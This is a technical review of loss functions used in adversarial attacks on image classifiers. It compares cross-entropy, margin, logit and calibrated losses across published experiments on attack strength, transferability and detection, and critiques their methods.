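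f4 has half the gradient of output l1 and the same problem. The attack needs a large c to move away from the original image, but that c is far too large once the gradient grows. The paper reports an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. When the search for c covered values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c for f4 was 10⁶, close to the inverse of the gradient at the original image.

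The paper applies the same explanation to cross-entropy, where it doesn't work. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − p_t). Along the same path, its size falls from almost 1 to about 0.5 as the target's probability rises to one half. The change is a factor of two, compared with about half a million for f4, so a single value of c can easily work along the whole path. The paper labels the measured gradients as f1's, but the labels may have been mixed up, because it also writes f1 in an inequality meant to describe f4.

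A better explanation comes from comparing f1 with f7. If a classifier had only two classes, the target and one rival r, cross-entropy would be

$$-\log p_t=\log\!\big(1+e^{\,z_r-z_t}\big),$$

which is f7 apart from a constant. So f7 is cross-entropy with every class left out except the target and its strongest rival. It did almost as well as the margin loss (3.43 against 3.41), which means that the logarithm and the exponentials did little harm. Assuming f1 was ordinary cross-entropy, the gap between 3.43 and 4.11 must come from the other eight classes.

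The attack minimises distance and loss together. With the margin loss, it looks for the closest image on the boundary of the target class. With cross-entropy, it looks for the closest image that gives the target a certain probability, and it may use part of the change to lower the probabilities of classes that would not have been predicted anyway.

Suppose there are ten classes, with a logit of 4 for the original class, 0 for the target and 2 for each of the others, and that an attack can change each logit independently and equally easily. The smallest successful change lowers the original class to 2 and raises the target to 2, a distance of 2.83. An attack that minimises the squared distance plus c times cross-entropy, with the smallest c that succeeds, which is 8, lowers the original class only to 3.04, raises the target to 3.04 and lowers the other eight to 1.74. The distance is then 3.27,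 or 16% more. Logits in a real network don't move independently, so the similarity to the measured gap of about 20% may be partly coincidence, but the example shows that a gap of this size can occur without a vanishing gradient.

### Counting steps on ImageNet

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how many steps an attack takes to reach the target. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used deep network for photographs, and made 1,000 targeted examples with each loss. The objective had no distance term. In one experiment they multiplied every gradient by 0.0005. In the other they rescaled each step so that the absolute changes to all input values added up to 5. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of steps before the prediction first changed to the target.

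| Direction of the step | Equal multiplier | Equal size of step |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 ± 71 | 55 ± 28 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 ± 37 | 116 ± 52 |
| Logit loss gradient | 134 ± 72 | 80 ± 47 |
| Margin gradient | 126 ± 73 | 95 ± 52 |

With 1,000 images per loss, the standard errors are below 3 steps, so most of these differences aren't due to chance. But the first column doesn't separate the effect of a step's direction from the effect of its length. Taking the sign sets every nonzero entry of the gradient to 1 or −1, which makes the steps much longer, and the signed attack was the fastest in that column. Ozbulak and colleagues themselves consider the equal-multiplier test unsuitable for judging speed.

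The second column is fairer to the three unsigned losses, but it puts the signed attack at a disadvantage. The fixed size of the step is an l1 size. For a gradient g with n entries and a small step of l1 size s, the loss falls by approximately

$$s\,\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}{\lVert g\rVert_1}\ \text{ along the gradient,}\qquad s\,\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{n}\ \text{ along its sign.}$$

For any network, when the total absolute change is fixed at s, a step along the gradient lowers the loss to first order at least as much as a step along its sign, because ‖g‖₁² is at most n‖g‖₂². If the gradient is (4, 2, 1, 0.5) and s is 0.4, the loss falls by 1.13 along the gradient and by 0.75 along the sign. If the experiment had instead fixed the largest change to any one input value, the signed step would have lowered the loss at least as much as the gradient step, by a similar argument. Signed cross-entropy's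 last place is therefore weak evidence about how well it works in PGD with an l-infinity budget.

The two results for the signed attack are also hard to reconcile. If the images were the usual size for ResNet-50, 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, a signed step changed each value by 0.0005 in the first experiment and by about 0.00003 in the second. The attack took 80 iterations with the larger steps, so it should have taken far more than 116 with steps fifteen times smaller. One of the printed settings may be wrong, but that wouldn't affect the order of the losses within an experiment.

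The paper's explanation for cross-entropy's lead is that it lowers the original class's score as well as raising the target's. This can account for its lead over the logit loss (55 steps against 80), but not over the margin loss, which also does both. By the paper's theorem, cross-entropy and the margin loss have practically the same gradient while the original class has a probability above 0.9.

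The difference must therefore arise later in the attack or from the implementation of the margin loss. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and several similar classes may be close behind the original class after it loses its lead. The margin loss may then switch back and forth between them, while cross-entropy lowers their scores together.

The other possible explanation is the implementation. Ozbulak and colleagues set kappa to 20 and gave the two logit gradients separate multipliers, which they adjusted so that the target logit would end up 20 ahead. With the plain margin loss, kappa makes no difference before the first success, because the floor at −kappa isn't yet active, but the adjustable multipliers may have changed the attack's path from the start.

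### Reconciling the two rankings

In this experiment, the attack with the margin loss took more steps than the one with the logit loss but ended closer to its starting point. This can happen because steps can partly cancel each other out.

The conflict over distance is more serious. Cross-entropy had the smallest l2 change in Ozbulak and colleagues' results, but a clearly larger one than the margin loss in Carlini and Wagner's. Ozbulak and colleagues measured the change when the label first became the target, before the attack had a chance to reduce it. Carlini and Wagner kept optimising after that, with a distance term that pulled the image back towards the original, so their figures show how small the change can get after a long search.

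The margin loss also works particularly well in a weighted sum with a distance term. When kappa is zero, only the distance term acts once the target class scores highest, whereas cross-entropy keeps pushing the input past the boundary by an amount that depends on the weight c. This advantage disappears in a search without a distance term.

The datasets and networks also differ, and neither paper varied these factors one at a time. The results are compatible if cross-entropy gives a good direction for reaching the target but defines the closest successful image poorly. The f7 result fits this explanation. An easy, direct test would be to run the plain margin loss, f7 and cross-entropy on the same ImageNet images, with and without a distance term.

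The choice of loss makes little difference to computing time. Ozbulak and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds for cross-entropy and 5.8 seconds for the margin loss over 250 iterations with equal step sizes. They attribute the Carlini-Wagner attack's reputation for slowness to its extensive search for the smallest change.

### Which losses leave traces

The same paper asks whether a neural network can learn to recognise the attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues generated 50,000 adversarial images with each loss and trained five networks to tell them from genuine photographs. They first trained a separate detector for each loss. These are the overall accuracies, where guessing would give about 50%:

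| Loss | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59% | 79% | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Signed cross-entropy | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Logit | 94% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Margin | 74% | 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

AlexNet, the weakest network, recognised only 30% of the cross-entropy examples and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. The differences between attacks nearly disappear with the strongest network, ResNet-152. When one detector was trained on all four attacks together, AlexNet caught 53% of the examples made with cross-entropy, 52% with the margin loss, 76% with signed cross-entropy and 71% with the logit loss, while ResNet-152 caught between 93% and 99% of each kind.

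The attacks changed the images by different amounts, and a larger change is normally easier to detect, so these results don't establish that cross-entropy and the margin loss are stealthier. A fair comparison of the losses would need changes of equal size. A signed step may also leave an unusually regular pattern, because it moves nearly every input value by the same amount, even where the gradient is tiny.

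Ozbulak and colleagues regard this kind of training as an effective way to detect adversarial images on ImageNet, contrary to an earlier conclusion based on smaller images. They needed a very large set of examples because training with fewer gave inconsistent results. None of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector, though, so the accuracies are what a defender could expect against an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists.

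### A reversal that depends on the optimiser

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) report another conflict, this time within one paper, *LP-BFGS Attack*. Their attacks are untargeted and change only a small number k of input values, chosen in advance for their influence on the prediction. They find the changes with BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients. The full matrix of second derivatives would take 144 gigabytes for a 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet image, but it is small for a few hundred values.

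They state that cross-entropy was the weakest loss on CIFAR-10 and the strongest on ImageNet. Their own results don't bear this out. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy did worse than the margin loss on one network, called Res-20, and better on the other, called NIN, at every value of k. Here are the success rates for k = 100, with the mean l2 change in brackets:

| Network | BFGS, cross-entropy | BFGS, margin | Adam, margin |
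|---|---|---|---|
| Res-20 (CIFAR-10) | 96.7% (3.94) | 98.0% (1.13) | 98.5% (0.58) |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 97.5% (4.48) | 90.1% (1.17) | 97.0% (0.85) |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 48.0% (3.81) | 40.2% (1.68) | 42.2% (1.16) |
| Res-34 (ImageNet) | 52.2% (4.21) | 44.6% (1.83) | 47.9% (1.25) |

Even the result for Res-20 is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues also tested a margin between log probabilities as a third loss, but it is identical to the margin between logits, since log p_y − log p_i = z_y − z_i. On Res-34 with k = 1,000, the two losses had success rates of 83.9% and 87.2%, a difference of 3.3 percentage points that must come from rounding or some other incidental variation between runs. The gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss on Res-20 was hardly larger, with cross-entropy trailing by 1.3 to 3.6 points.

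Cross-entropy has a larger advantage on the other three networks, but it also makes larger changes to the image. Its untargeted form minimises log p_y, which has no lower limit, and with c set to 1,000 the distance term could do little to restrain it. The margin loss, with kappa at zero, reaches its minimum at the class boundary. On Res-34 with k = 1,000, cross-entropy succeeded on 97.6% of images with a mean l2 change of 12.75, and the margin loss on 83.9% with a change of 2.69. These results reflect different trade-offs between success and distance, so they don't show which loss is better at a given distance.

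The last column suggests that the optimiser was a further cause. It shows the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack restricted to the same input values, with the same c and kappa but with Adam as the optimiser. On NIN, replacing BFGS with Adam raised the margin loss's success rate from 90.1% to 97.0%, so BFGS had missed some adversarial examples. On Res-34 with k = 1,000, the rate rose to 96.2%, close to the figure for cross-entropy. On VGG-19, changing the optimiser made little difference.

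A likely reason is that BFGS assumes a smooth objective. The margin loss has a kink wherever the highest-scoring rival class changes and another where the loss reaches its floor, and a curvature estimate from one side of a kink is wrong on the other. Cross-entropy is smooth in the logits. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that cross-entropy amplifies the difference between the true label and the others, but that doesn't explain why Adam does so much better with the margin loss. The choice of optimizer seems to matter less among first-order methods. Carlini and Wagner found solutions of the same quality with plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam, though Adam found them faster.

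### Averages over 43 defended models

In the largest of these comparisons, Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained to resist l-infinity changes. They ran PGD, PGD with momentum and their own variant, APGD, each for the same number of iterations. APGD halves its step size whenever progress stalls and restarts from the best image found so far. The table gives the average robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The PGD column is for PGD with momentum and a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget, the version of PGD that did best most often.

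| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered the average by more than four percentage points, while changing the algorithm lowered it by one or two. The margin loss and DLR perform almost equally with PGD, and DLR does slightly better with APGD.

If cross-entropy fails completely on one model where another loss succeeds, an average over 43 models moves by only about two points. Croce and Hein also compared the margin loss and DLR model by model, over all versions of the attack. The margin loss was as much as 21% worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5% better. This is a good reason to use DLR by default when nobody will check each model individually, but it doesn't show that DLR is stronger on a typical model. On models trained against l2 changes,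 all three losses gave nearly the same results.

These losses are all untargeted, so the figures can't be applied to targeted attacks. Some of the four-point gap probably arises because untargeted cross-entropy is flat at the start of an attack. Lee and Chandrakasan's experiments suggest that choosing a target would remove that part of the gap.

Changing the loss can't help a gradient-based attack if the network's own gradients are useless, because it only reweights them. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can then switch many values on or off, so the prediction jumps and the gradient doesn't show where the jumps lead. They report that in some cases an attack that never computes a gradient optimises the same loss better.

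### Attacks that see only the output

A score-based attack submits images to the network and reads the scores for each class. Some of these attacks still depend on gradients indirectly. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, analyse one called natural evolution strategies, or NES. It tries many small random changes ξ around the current image μ and averages them, weighting each by the value of the objective f that it produced. For a small σ,

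$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\mu+\sigma\xi)\,\xi\big]\approx\sigma\,\nabla f(\mu),$$

so the average points approximately along the gradient. What holds for gradients therefore largely holds for NES, and a nearly flat loss is even more of a problem because sampling noise can drown the weak signal.

Roith and colleagues use the margin loss for untargeted attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones. With NES, at most 1.7% of the attacks in either setting failed on three undefended ImageNet networks. The targeted attacks needed many more queries. On one network, they averaged 10,164 per successful attack, compared with 1,388 for untargeted attacks. Because the goal and the loss changed together, we can't tell how much of this difference, if any, is due to the loss.

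Square Attack adds random square patches to the image and keeps a patch only if it improves the loss. The size of the improvement doesn't matter, and neither does the size of any gradient, so two losses that always rank images in the same order give the same attack. Targeted cross-entropy and output l1 both fall whenever p_t rises, so the attack keeps the same patches with either loss, apart from ties caused by rounding. It can keep different patches with the margin loss, which also depends on the highest-scoring non-target class.

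Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, compared losses for an untargeted Square Attack on ResNet-50, with a budget of 8/255 per input value and up to 15,000 queries. Cross-entropy succeeded on 85.0% of the images and the margin loss on 98.7%. Square Attack uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients can't explain the gap. Tariolle and Yger attribute it to what they call class drift. With untargeted cross-entropy, the attack accepts any patch that lowers the true class's probability, whichever classes gain from it. On ImageNet, the freed probability can spread over hundreds of classes without any of them becoming the most probable.

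To test this, they ran the attack briefly with untargeted cross-entropy, then made the highest-scoring wrong class the target and continued with targeted cross-entropy. Success rose to 98.0%, nearly the same as with the margin loss. Adding the same switch to the margin loss changed nothing, presumably because that loss already targets the highest-scoring wrong class.

Success depended heavily on the choice of target. A run with a random wrong class as the target succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 81% for untargeted cross-entropy with a budget of 10,000. Targeting the second most likely class on the original image raised success to 96%. Cross-entropy is therefore a weak loss for Square Attack in its untargeted form, but not when it has a suitable target.

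The evidence for a gap between the losses is thin, however. The main experiments used 100 images per network, which can't produce a success rate of 98.7%. That rate fits 74 out of 75, so the two losses may not have been tested on the same images. ResNet-50 was the only one of five ordinary networks on which untargeted cross-entropy ever failed within 10,000 queries. On two adversarially trained networks, choosing a target made no significant difference. Most attacks on those networks either succeeded within 100 steps or never succeeded, so a better direction could have changed few of the outcomes.

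Tariolle and Yger recommend their switch for attackers who see only probabilities, arguing that the margin loss requires logits. But an attacker can also compute the margin loss from the logarithms of the probabilities, if these are not rounded much.

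## Losses for targeted examples that must transfer to another model

The attacker has gradients for only one model, called the source. A targeted example that barely succeeds against the source lies just inside the region of images that the source labels as the target class. Another model trained for the same task has a different border for this region, so the example often falls outside it.

Suppose the target's logit starts 10 below the leading class's on both models, and changes to the image close this gap half as fast on the second model as on the source. When the two logits are equal on the source, the target is still 5 behind on the second model. The attack succeeds there only if it continues until the target leads by more than 10 on the source. A loss that keeps increasing the target's lead after the label has changed can therefore help, unless the change to the image has no effect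 on the second model, for example because the attack exploits a quirk of the source model.

Carlini and Wagner tested transfer on MNIST with their margin loss, in which κ sets how far the target class's logit must lead every other logit. Between ordinary networks, the share of examples that transferred rose with κ and approached 100% near κ = 20. Against a defensively distilled network, the attack needed κ = 40. A lead of 20 already makes the target about 500 million times as likely as any other class on the source model, far more than is needed to change the label.

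Their attack had no limit on distance, so a larger kappa also meant a larger change to the image. Later research on ImageNet mostly sets a fixed limit, usually 16 units per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, and compares how well different losses work within it.

### Cross-entropy and the Poincaré distance

Most of these attacks use PGD with momentum. They keep a running sum of gradients and step by its sign:

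$$g_{i+1}=\mu\,g_i+\frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1},\qquad x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\big).$$

The usual loss was targeted cross-entropy, whose gradient becomes small once the target's probability is high. Li, Deng and colleagues (2020) argued in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* that old gradients then dominate the momentum sum and the attack stops adapting, which they call "noise curing". Dividing each gradient by its size doesn't fully solve this, because with a momentum decay factor of μ = 1, the twentieth gradient supplies only a twentieth of the total, however informative it is.

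They wanted a loss whose gradient grows near the target, and took one from the Poincaré ball, a model of curved space in which distances become infinite at the surface:

$$L_{Po}=\mathrm{arccosh}\!\left(1+\frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert_2^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert_2^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert_2^2)}\right).$$

Here u is the vector of logits divided by its l1 norm, and v is e_t with its 1 reduced to 0.9999, because e_t itself would be infinitely far from u. Their algorithm leaves out the division by the gradient's size, so larger gradients count for more.

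In the paper's measurements, the gradient of this loss grew mildly during the attack, while that of cross-entropy shrank. But with 1,000 classes, u stays far from the region where the loss is steep. If the target's logit is 20 and the other 999 have absolute values of 1, the target's entry in u is only 0.02. Raising that logit from 1 to 20 lowers the loss only from 9.90 to 9.87.

Li and colleagues also objected that cross-entropy doesn't require the image to move away from its true class. That is a little unfair, since cross-entropy lowers the true class's logit for as long as that class is likely. They added a triplet loss, which simplifies to

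$$L_{trip}=\max\!\left(\frac{|z_y|-|z_t|}{\lVert z\rVert_2}+\gamma,\;0\right),$$

with γ = 0.007 and a weight of 0.01 in the total. This is a margin between the true class and the target, divided by the length of the logit vector. In the example above, that length is about 37, so the term reaches zero once the target leads the true class by 0.26. It does little to build a large lead.

Li and colleagues optimized adversarial images against five ImageNet networks together and tested them on a sixth. After 20 iterations with random resizing of the input, the average success rate was 29.1% with cross-entropy, 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with both new terms. Success on the source networks also rose, from 81.2% to 88.2%. An attack with full access to the source networks that still fails on almost a fifth of the images probably hasn't converged, so the comparison may have measured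 speed of convergence as much as transferability.

### The logit loss and the number of iterations

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, ran the attacks for longer and tried the plain logit loss, −z_t, whose constant gradient neither fades like that of cross-entropy nor grows like that of the Poincaré distance. They repeated the test with held-out networks, and these are the average success rates:

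| Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 87.7% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 56.8% | 84.4% |
| Logit | 57.8% | 88.1% |

The Poincaré and triplet loss led cross-entropy by 5.2 percentage points after 20 iterations but trailed it by 3.3 after 100, so its advantage in this test came entirely from stopping early. Over the same iterations, the logit loss's lead over cross-entropy shrank from 6.2 points to 0.4. The test is easy because each held-out network resembles some of the source networks.

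When the attack used a single source model, stopping early hid differences between losses instead of exaggerating them. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another image classifier, the logit loss led cross-entropy by 2.4 points after 20 iterations and by 29.9 after 300. The Poincaré and triplet loss went from 0.2 points behind cross-entropy to 12.1 ahead, but it trailed throughout when the examples were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50.

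With steps of 2 units and a budget of 16, a pixel reaches its limit after eight steps in one direction, so the extra iterations mainly rearrange the perturbation rather than enlarge it. Zhao and colleagues randomly resized and padded the image before computing each gradient, so every iteration used a different version of it. This transformation alone made targeted examples transfer fairly well, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone made little difference. The researchers suggest that the random variation keeps the attack from fitting peculiarities of the source model.

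### Why the logit loss transfers better

Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage to cross-entropy's vanishing gradient. This can't be the whole explanation, because the update rule in their paper divides each gradient by its size before adding it to the running sum, so a small gradient counts as much as a large one. The vanishing gradient would matter if their code skipped this division, as Li and colleagues' algorithm does.

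Their own comparison with the margin loss is more informative, because without a floor the margin loss also has a gradient that doesn't fade. The logit loss still transferred far better, whether or not the margin loss had a floor, and early in the attack the margin loss did worse than cross-entropy. The gradient's direction must therefore matter as well as its size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that lowering the other classes' logits interferes with raising the target's logit as far as possible.

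Whether cross-entropy or the logit loss works better depends on the target class. When the target was the second most likely class on the original image, the reported success rates were 89.9% with cross-entropy and 83.8% with the logit loss. When it was the least likely of 1,000 classes, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. An evaluation that uses only easy targets would therefore favour cross-entropy.

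Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, repeated this test with examples transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Their figures for the logit loss were almost the same, but cross-entropy reached only 77.4% and 7.0%. The cross-entropy figures look doubtful because they include 23.7% for the 500th most likely class, while the same paper reports 42.7% for cross-entropy on the same two networks with the dataset's preset targets. These two rates should be similar if the preset targets are roughly random.

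The logit loss also wasn't the best in every test. When Zhao and colleagues started from random noise and set no limit on the change, examples made with the combined Poincaré and triplet loss transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 88.1% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the logit loss.

### Raising the target also raises other classes

Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 images during the attack. With cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes grew quickly and then levelled off. With the logit loss, the lead kept growing, but the logits of other classes also rose considerably. They argue that an image needs a large lead to cross another model's decision boundaries, and they criticize the logit loss for also raising the competing logits.

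This happens because the last layer computes every class's logit, W_j·φ + b_j, from the same image features φ. The logit loss moves φ along the target's weights, W_t, which also raises any class whose weights point in a similar direction. Suppose W_t = (1, 0) and a rival has W_r = (0.6, 0.8). Moving φ by a distance of 10 has these effects:

| Direction of the move | Target's logit | Rival's logit | Gain in lead |
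|---|---|---|---|
| W_t (logit loss) | +10.0 | +6.0 | 4.0 |
| W_t − ½W_r | +8.7 | +1.2 | 7.4 |
| W_t − W_r (margin loss) | +4.5 | −4.5 | 8.9 |

The margin loss gives the largest lead over this rival class but less than half the rise in the target's logit, so it is a poor choice if the second model has a different strongest rival. Subtracting half of the rival's weights keeps most of both gains, which may be why losses between the two extremes transfer best.

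### Temperature, margin and angle

Weng and colleagues got such intermediate losses by calibrating the logits, or rescaling them before computing the loss. Their simplest version divides the logits by a temperature T (equivalently, multiplies them by α = 1/T) and then uses cross-entropy.

Suppose the target has a logit of 30, one rival has 20 and the other 998 classes have 0. With T = 1, nearly all the downward push goes to the rival. With T = 5, the rival gets about 5% of it, still 55 times as much as each of the 998 classes. With T = 100, the rival and the 998 classes all get almost the same share.

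At very high temperatures, the loss pushes down the other classes almost equally, so its gradient with respect to φ is about −(W_t − W̄)/T, where W̄ is the average weight vector. Since W̄ is close to zero, this is approximately the logit loss's gradient divided by T, and an attack with sign steps makes nearly the same changes with either loss. Success rates from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 were also similar in experiments, at 72.3% with T = 100 and 71.8% with the logit loss.

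The best temperature depends on the source network. Weng and colleagues' margin calibration removes the need to choose one by dividing all the logits by the gap between the two highest. Once the target class has the highest logit, its calibrated logit is exactly 1 above the next highest, so its probability stays below 0.73 and the gradient can't vanish.

Their angle calibration drops softmax and minimises

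$$L_{angle}=-\frac{W_t\cdot\phi}{\lVert W_t\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert}.$$

This loss is the negative cosine of the angle between the features φ and the target's weights W_t, so making φ longer doesn't lower the loss unless φ also turns towards W_t.

The table gives the average success rates over five runs. The last column uses VGG-16, an older network, as the source.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations | VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, 300 iterations |
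|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Poincaré and triplet | 27.9% | 51.2% | 54.8% | 0.5% |
| Logit | 31.4% | 64.0% | 71.8% | 13.9% |
| Temperature, T = 5 | 33.3% | 69.9% | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Temperature, T = 10 | 31.6% | 68.5% | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Margin calibration | 33.3% | 65.8% | 76.5% | 14.5% |
| Angle | 38.9% | 72.5% | 77.2% | 0.5% |
| T = 5 and angle together | 34.5% | 74.3% | 82.4% | 2.3% |

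On ResNet-50, calibration improves on the logit loss by about five or six points after 300 iterations, and by more when the attack combines temperature with the angle. The angle loss leads clearly after 20 iterations but not after 300. On VGG-16, the angle loss fails almost completely, and Weng and colleagues have no explanation for this. The ResNet-50 results are therefore not enough to justify using any single calibration on an untested source network.

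Margin calibration comes closest in this table, but it does badly on unlikely targets. When the target was the least likely class, it succeeded 23.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and 58.8% for T = 5. This is probably because two wrong classes often have nearly equal logits before the target becomes the top class. Dividing by the small gap between them acts like a very low temperature, and with T = 0.5 only 19.5% of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

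A temperature also helps attacks that train a network to generate the changes instead of optimising each image separately. Weng and colleagues trained such networks using ResNet-50 as the source. The resulting images reached the target on four other networks 76% of the time on average with ordinary cross-entropy, and 90% of the time with T = 5.

They found no such gain against Google's commercial image-recognition service. Out of 100 images, the target appeared among the returned labels for 16 with the logit loss, 15 with T = 5 and 12 with margin calibration. With so few images, these differences could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues had found a larger gap between older losses on the same service, with 18 successes for the logit loss and 7 for cross-entropy.

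### Normalised calibration

Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, tried to find one rule that suits every source network. They divide the logits by

$$C=\frac{z_{\pi_1}-\mu}{\sigma T},$$

where z_π₁ is the highest logit, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the logits, and T is usually 2. The attack then applies softmax and cross-entropy.

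C acts as an adaptive temperature. If 1,000 logits follow a bell curve, the highest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so C is 1.6. If the target logit is higher than the others and the others are all equal, it is 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, so C is 15.8. The temperature therefore increases as the target logit rises above the others, passing through the range in which fixed temperatures worked well.

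Despite its name, normalised calibration doesn't remove the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves C unchanged, so the calibrated logits also become 10 times as large. Weng, Luo and Li also tested dividing by σT alone, which removes the scale, but success rates were slightly lower. They attribute this to σ growing during the attack, which flattens the probabilities too much.

They compared the losses on four source networks, one of them a ResNet-50 with adversarial training against small l2 changes. Each figure is an average over 16 models:

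| Loss | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 34.8% | 55.7% | 24.2% | 9.2% |
| Temperature, T = 5 | 37.3% | 58.8% | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Temperature, T = 10 | 37.1% | 57.6% | 25.7% | 9.3% |
| Margin calibration | 37.1% | 58.5% | 25.4% | 9.5% |
| Normalised calibration | 37.8% | 60.6% | 26.1% | 9.4% |

Normalised calibration narrowly leads on three of the four source networks. Elsewhere, the paper gives 37.7%, 59.6%, 25.3% and 9.4% for what appears to be the same attack. The two sets of figures differ by up to one point, which is as large as most of the gaps between the calibrations. The evidence that calibration beats the logit loss is much stronger than the evidence that any particular calibration is best.

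The averages also include the source model, on which nearly every attack succeeds. For Inception-v3 with the logit loss, the average over the other 15 models is only about 3%. Changing the loss hardly helps when the source model yields such poor directions for attacking other models.

### The loss compared with the rest of the attack

The 2024 experiments also show how much depends on the other parts of the attack. With ResNet-50 as the source and the logit loss throughout, these were the average success rates over the same 16 models, and the gain from switching to normalised calibration:

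| Method added to the attack | Logit loss | Gain from normalised calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 24.7% | 1.0 points |
| The same, then shrinking back to the original size | 34.8% | 2.9 points |
| Projecting the image onto random 3D objects | 53.7% | 2.9 points |
| Mixing in features from clean images | 58.2% | 4.2 points |

Changing the method raised success by up to 33.5 points, while changing the loss added at most 4.2. Normalised calibration lowered success by 0.3 points when combined with a method that averages gradients over scaled copies of the image. Like input transformations, feature mixing is meant to keep the attack from relying too much on the source model, but it takes place inside the network.

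The source model matters too. The same attack with the logit loss had an average success rate of about 30% on the 14 other models when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50, and 50% when it was an adversarially trained one. The loss still matters. Replacing cross-entropy with a better loss, as all these attacks had already done, raised the success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 by about 30 points.

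Vision transformers are a harder test because they compare patches of the image with one another, whereas all the source models here are convolutional networks. These are the average success rates over five transformers, calculated from Weng and colleagues' results:

| Attack | From ResNet-50 | From adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding, logit loss | 1.4% | 18.5% |
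| Mixing in clean features, logit loss | 21.8% | 50.7% |
| Mixing in truncated features, logit loss | 22.6% | 52.7% |
| Mixing in truncated features, normalised calibration | 25.1% | 56.9% |

Truncating means removing the strongest component of the clean features before mixing them in. Success rates differed widely between transformers, which the averages don't show. The last attack in the table, with the ordinary ResNet-50 as the source, succeeded 52.4% of the time on LeViT, which combines a transformer with convolutions, and 4.5% of the time on the original ViT. Using the adversarially trained source raised the rate on ViT to 32.6%.

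Some newer methods add terms that reward particular internal features, and the output loss affects how well these work. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) adds a reward for similar features in the whole image and in parts of it. This helped less with the logit loss than with cross-entropy, which the paper attributes to the logit loss growing without limit while the similarity is bounded. Cross-entropy's gradient shrinks once the attack succeeds, so the added term gains influence, whereas the logit loss's gradient does not fade in this way. Attackers who add such a term need to choose its weight to suit the output loss.

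Other recent work changes how the attack optimises the loss. *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* identifies problems in three common objectives and proposes an adversarial optimisation scheme to reduce them. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient* (2025) makes an untargeted perturbation compete with the targeted one during the search. It also adds a distance term that moves the image's internal features into the target class's region and away from those of other classes. It reports a 16.1% improvement in targeted transfer over earlier competition-based attacks. Because the method changes both the search and the objective, this figure doesn't show how much the distance term contributed.

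Among the output losses alone, normalised calibration has the best published averages, but its lead over a temperature of 5 or 10 is so small that it could be noise. A fixed temperature is simpler, and more evidence supports it on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. On VGG-16, the plain logit loss did better than either temperature.

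## Penalty terms for detectors that use confidence scores

A large lead over the other classes helps a targeted example transfer and evade a common kind of detector, which uses the classifier's own output to reject any input classified with low confidence. This detector takes little compute because it needs no second network.

### Scores and thresholds

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability. The detector accepts an image if

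$$\max_i p_i\ge\tau$$

and rejects it otherwise, where τ is a threshold such as 0.9.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score for detecting ordinary mistakes and images unlike the training data. On CIFAR-10, a random correctly classified test image had a higher score than a random misclassified one 93% of the time. The score was less reliable as a measure of certainty. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images had an average confidence of 80%, and an MNIST network gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. These experiments did not include adversarial examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still describes the score as a general-purpose baseline that is not easy to beat.

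Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i .$$

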